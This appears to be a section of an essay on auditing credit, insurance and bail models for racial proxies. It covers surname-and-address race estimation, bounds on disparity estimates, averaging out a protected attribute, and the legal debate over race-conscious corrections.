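When nobody has asked, companies and government agencies often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

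P(A | surname, district) ∝ P(A | surname) × P(district | A)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose that 40 percent of people with the rejected applicant's surname are Black, and that 0.6 percent of the region's Black residents and 0.1 percent of its other residents live in her district. The formula gives 0.40 × 0.006 = 0.0024 for Black people and 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for everyone else. The estimated chance that she is Black is the first number divided by the total, or 80 percent. If she lived instead in a district with 0.1 percent of the region's Black residents and 0.2 percent of its other residents, the estimate would be 25 percent. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

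These estimates will be wrong about many individuals, and the errors can shrink or exaggerate a gap between groups. In the earlier lending example, 80 percent of northerners and 20 percent of southerners belong to group 1. An auditor who knows only where each applicant lives could count each northerner as 0.8 of a member of group 1 and 0.2 of a member of group 0, weight southerners the opposite way, and compare the groups' refusal rates. Or the auditor could plot refusals against the probability of belonging to group 1, fit a straight line, and read off the difference in refusal rates between probabilities of 0 and 1. The table compares both estimates with the true gap, in percentage points, for three invented lenders.

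| Whom the lender refuses | True gap | Weighted estimate | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of northerners and 20% of southerners | 18 | 18 | 50 |
| 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 | 30 | 11 | 30 |
| In the north, 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0; in the south, 40% and 15% | 31 | 15 | 42 |

The weighted estimate is right when refusals depend only on location. When they depend only on group, it badly understates the gap, because each group's estimated rate includes many people from the other group. The straight line is right when refusals depend only on group, and badly overstates the gap when they depend only on location. If the auditor assigned everyone to their likelier group, he would get gaps of 30, 18 and 25 points, which is too high for the first lender and too low for the other two.

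For the third lender, the true value lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, this happens whenever two comparisons have the same result. The first is whether, among people with the same estimated probability, the lender refuses actual members of group 1 more often or less often than other people. The second is whether, among actual members of the same group, it refuses people with a higher estimated probability more often or less often. If both results are "more often", the weighted estimate is the lower bound and the straight-line estimate is the upper bound. If both are "less often", the bounds are reversed. If the results differ, the two estimates are either both too high or both too low.

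To answer these questions, the auditor needs to know the true race of a small sample of people, perhaps from a survey or voter registration records. In tests on voter data and on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, Elzayn and colleagues obtained bounds up to 5.5 times as tight as those from earlier methods. The third lender's range of 15 to 42 points is still wide, but it rules out equal treatment of the two groups.

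Estimated race is much less useful for testing whether a postcode is a proxy, because the estimate is partly based on the address. If the auditor used location alone, every northerner would have a probability of 0.8, and adding that number to the model would give it no information beyond location, so the control test would be impossible. Surnames help only to the extent that they distinguish between neighbours.

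### Averaging out the protected attribute

Suppose the auditor does have real records, and the control test shows that location predicts default only because it indicates group. The lender could delete location, but retraining would shift its weight to the next-best proxies. The lender could then delete those too, along with every other input that correlates with race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) studied records of 264,379 men whom New York City courts released before trial. Every input they examined, including age, current charge and past convictions, was correlated with race, so deleting all correlated inputs would have left the model with none.

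A better remedy replaces the guess about group inside the blind score. The lender trains a model with A, calculates what each applicant's score would be as a member of each group, and averages the results using the groups' shares of the whole population:

score = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a)

The weights are now the same for everyone, so an applicant's features can no longer raise or lower the score by acting as a proxy for group. The lender needs A to train the model but not to score new applicants. Lindholm and colleagues propose this method for insurance prices. In their health insurance example, if half the customers were women, averaging would cut the extra claims attributed to smoking from 5.3 to 1.7 per 100 people.

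The groups are equally large in both versions of the lending example, so each gets a weight of one half. In version one, where only group matters, everyone's score becomes 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. In version two, where only location matters, the scores don't change.

| Model | Version one: north, south | Version two: north, south |
|---|---|---|
| Blind model with location | 9%, 6% | 9%, 6% |
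| Location deleted | 7.5%, 7.5% | 7.5%, 7.5% |
| Trained with group, then averaged | 7.5%, 7.5% | 9%, 6% |

Deleting location removes it whether or not it was a stand-in for group, whereas averaging removes only the part that was.

In version one, averaging lowers northerners' scores and raises southerners' scores, whatever their group. The strongest argument for it is the 1,000 northerners from group 0, who have a 5 percent chance of default but were scored at 9 percent because of their neighbours. The 4,000 northerners from group 1 also benefit, although their old scores were already below their true risk of 10 percent. If the lender sets interest rates by score, the 4,000 southerners from group 0 pay for this, since their scores rise from 6 to 7.5 percent although their true risk is only 5 percent. The Supreme Court accepted the same kind of subsidy in the case about women's pensions.

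The scores also become less accurate. The typical gap between a person's score and true risk (the root of the average squared difference) rises from 2 to 2.5 percentage points, and the model can no longer rank people by risk. Suppose the lender refuses people with scores above 8 percent because a default costs 11.5 times what a good loan earns. With the blind model, it lends only in the south, and its profit equals the earnings on 1,250 good loans. After averaging, it lends to everybody and makes half that profit.

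The same calculation can make a model more accurate if Y was unfair. In the hiring example, where managers underrated group 1, averaging gives everyone a 35 percent chance of being rated strong. This correctly treats the groups as equal, although the model would appear less accurate when tested against the managers' ratings. But if the managers had marked down everyone from the north because of who lives there, averaging would leave the model as unfair as before.

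Yang and Dobbie tested averaging on the New York records. They simulated releasing the half of defendants whom a model rated least likely to miss their court date. About 76 percent of the defendants were Black.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each defendant's race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Trained with race, then averaged | 70.4% | 8.40% |
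| Trained only on white defendants | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Leaving race out accounted for most of the difference, and averaging added a little under one point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city over five years, this would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants, with 76 more missed court dates. The effect was small partly because race added little predictive information beyond the other inputs. With those inputs held equal, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. The simulation covers only men whom judges had released, so its results may not hold for those they detained.

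The last model in the table learns its weights from white defendants and applies them to everyone. Yang and Dobbie suggest this for cases where biased policing makes Black defendants' records unreliable, but it seems unlikely to solve that problem. If police arrest Black men for things they ignore when white men do them, three arrests are weaker evidence against a Black man than against a white man, yet a model trained on white defendants would treat them as equally strong.

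### Limiting influence, or searching for another model

Grabowicz and colleagues reach much the same result from a different rule, that removing A should not change how much influence the other features have. They measure a feature's influence by replacing its value with one from a randomly chosen person and recording how much the prediction changes. In the example of the clerks' interest rates, a blind model breaks the rule by giving weight to postcodes, which the clerks ignored. Averaging out race gives b − x₁ minus a constant, so postcodes have no influence.

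They prove that averaging preserves the influence of the permitted features taken together. They also build models that preserve each feature's influence separately, and these performed almost identically on artificial data. The rule does not help if a permitted feature, such as salary, is partly the result of discrimination. The lender would then have to correct the salaries before correcting its model, and it may know too little about the employer to do so.

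Their experiments also show a danger in methods that force groups' results closer together. In one artificial dataset, the outcome depended on neither the protected attribute nor a certain feature. Some of these methods still gave the feature more influence as its correlation with the protected attribute rose, because this helped them satisfy the fairness constraint. A lender that set out only to close a gap could end up using a proxy that its original model had ignored. On three real datasets, however, most of the competing methods produced smaller gaps between groups than averaging did, so the choice of method depends on whether one objects more to the gap or to the proxy.

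To search for a less discriminatory alternative, the lender trains many models with different features and settings, measures each one's accuracy and its results for each group, and looks for one that predicts nearly as well with a smaller gap between groups. The lender doesn't have to identify a proxy and needs A only to compare the finished models. But such a search doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the lending example. In both, dropping location would close a 60-point gap in refusal rates and halve the lender's profit, but in version two it would also mean ignoring a real difference in risk.

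Statistics cannot determine how much accuracy to give up in the search, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about, or which gap to measure. Banks and colleagues list several options, including whether the model selects each group at similar rates, whether its mistakes fall equally on each group, and whether a given score means the same thing for every group. A model that does well on one of these usually does badly on another, and they find that disparate impact law offers little guidance on which to choose.

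### Is correcting for race a form of discrimination?

The results of a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven would have made no Black candidate immediately eligible, so the city discarded them for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well, most of whom were white. Justice Antonin Scalia added that disparate impact law itself puts "a racial thumb on the scales", because it pushes employers to make decisions based on racial outcomes.

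Banks and colleagues think this reasoning could extend to models. If an employer finds that its screening model favours white applicants, and retrains it on reweighted data or replaces it with a less accurate model that has a smaller racial gap, it has acted because of race, as New Haven did. The Court has since become less tolerant of race-conscious decisions. In April 2026, in Louisiana v. Callais, it narrowed when the Voting Rights Act can justify drawing electoral districts with race in mind, and five weeks later a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues believe the Constitution should permit efforts to correct racial inequality, but they think the current Court may not.

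They also mention a narrower reading of Ricci, based on the fact that the firefighters had studied for months and taken the exam before the city discarded the results. A lender that corrects its model before anyone applies does not take away a result that applicants have already earned.

Yang and Dobbie defend averaging because it uses race only in training. Two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, and the procedure is meant to stop race from affecting anyone's result. They add that courts have not applied their strictest test to some official uses of race, such as census questions and police descriptions of suspects. Prince and Schwarcz, whom they quote, are less sure, and write that in a real sense the process "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination. In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody who used the method in practice.

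Their defence seems stronger for averaging than for most other corrections, because averaging is not meant to help any particular group. In the earlier car insurance example, averaging out sex would remove any discount that part-time workers get because part-time work is a proxy for sex, and women would pay more on average. A lender that picks a model because it approves more Black applicants faces more legal risk, particularly under the July 2026 rule, which covers criteria designed to advantage people by race. Yang and Dobbie doubt that a decision-maker could lawfully set different cut-offs for different races. Testing without correcting carries the least legal risk, and the Attorney General's 2025 memorandum even recommends checking neutral criteria for proxies.

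### Inputs, outputs and the meaning of race

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* summarises the legal scholar Talia Gillis's argument that looking for discrimination in a model's inputs is a mistake, which she calls the "input fallacy". Gillis simulated loan pricing with detailed mortgage records and concluded that inputs in large datasets interact in ways too complicated for anyone to tell by intuition which ones stand in for race. She wants regulators to examine the model's results instead, for example by checking whether it treats similar borrowers alike, or whether it treats protected groups better or worse than human lenders do.

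The hundred weak traits described earlier support her point about intuition. Her conclusion needs a qualification, because the most obvious results, the refusal rates for each group, are identical in the two lending versions. Other results would distinguish them. In version one, members of group 0 default equally often in both areas but get scores of 9 and 6 percent, whereas in version two everyone's score matches the default rate. An auditor could also subtract each person's averaged score from their blind score. The difference is 1.5 points up or down for everyone in version one, and zero for everyone in version two. The auditor doesn't have to name a suspicious feature to do this, but still needs records of A.

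Gamal objects that examining results also requires judgements about race. Someone has to decide which borrowers are similar and how much of a remaining gap is acceptable. A programmer who has accounted for everything that seems relevant and still finds a gap may be tempted to attribute it to race itself, as if races differed by nature.

Gamal's more fundamental objection to averaging is that it requires a lender to treat race and its proxies as two different things. But the race in a lender's records comes from what people call themselves or what an institution calls them, and both rely on shared ideas about ancestry, appearance and where people live. In the late nineteenth century, American census-takers had instructions to classify people of mixed Native American and white descent as white if they lived among white people, and as Indian if they lived among Indians. In such cases, officials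 used residence to decide a person's race, so it was more than a correlate of race. Gamal concludes that calling the corrected model "colorblind" makes sense only if one ignores this history.

Gamal does not dispute the statistics, and averaging is still useful because it stops the model from using other features to guess which box somebody ticked. The northerner from group 0 benefits from that whatever race is. But the objection undermines the claim that nothing racial remains. Yang and Dobbie define any disparity left after their correction as "not unwarranted". In a small invented dataset, their correction reduces the extra risk that a model attaches to a criminal record from 70.7 to 54.1 percentage points. The gap between Black and white defendants' average predicted risk falls from 35 to 27 points. If the police gave some Black defendants their records for conduct they overlooked in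 white people, part of those 27 points comes from racial discrimination and is unfair, even though Yang and Dobbie's definition classes it as "not unwarranted".

The difficulty is worse when race is estimated. An auditor who infers race from surnames and addresses assigns it partly by where people live, much as the census-takers did, and may then try to remove the influence of race from those same addresses.
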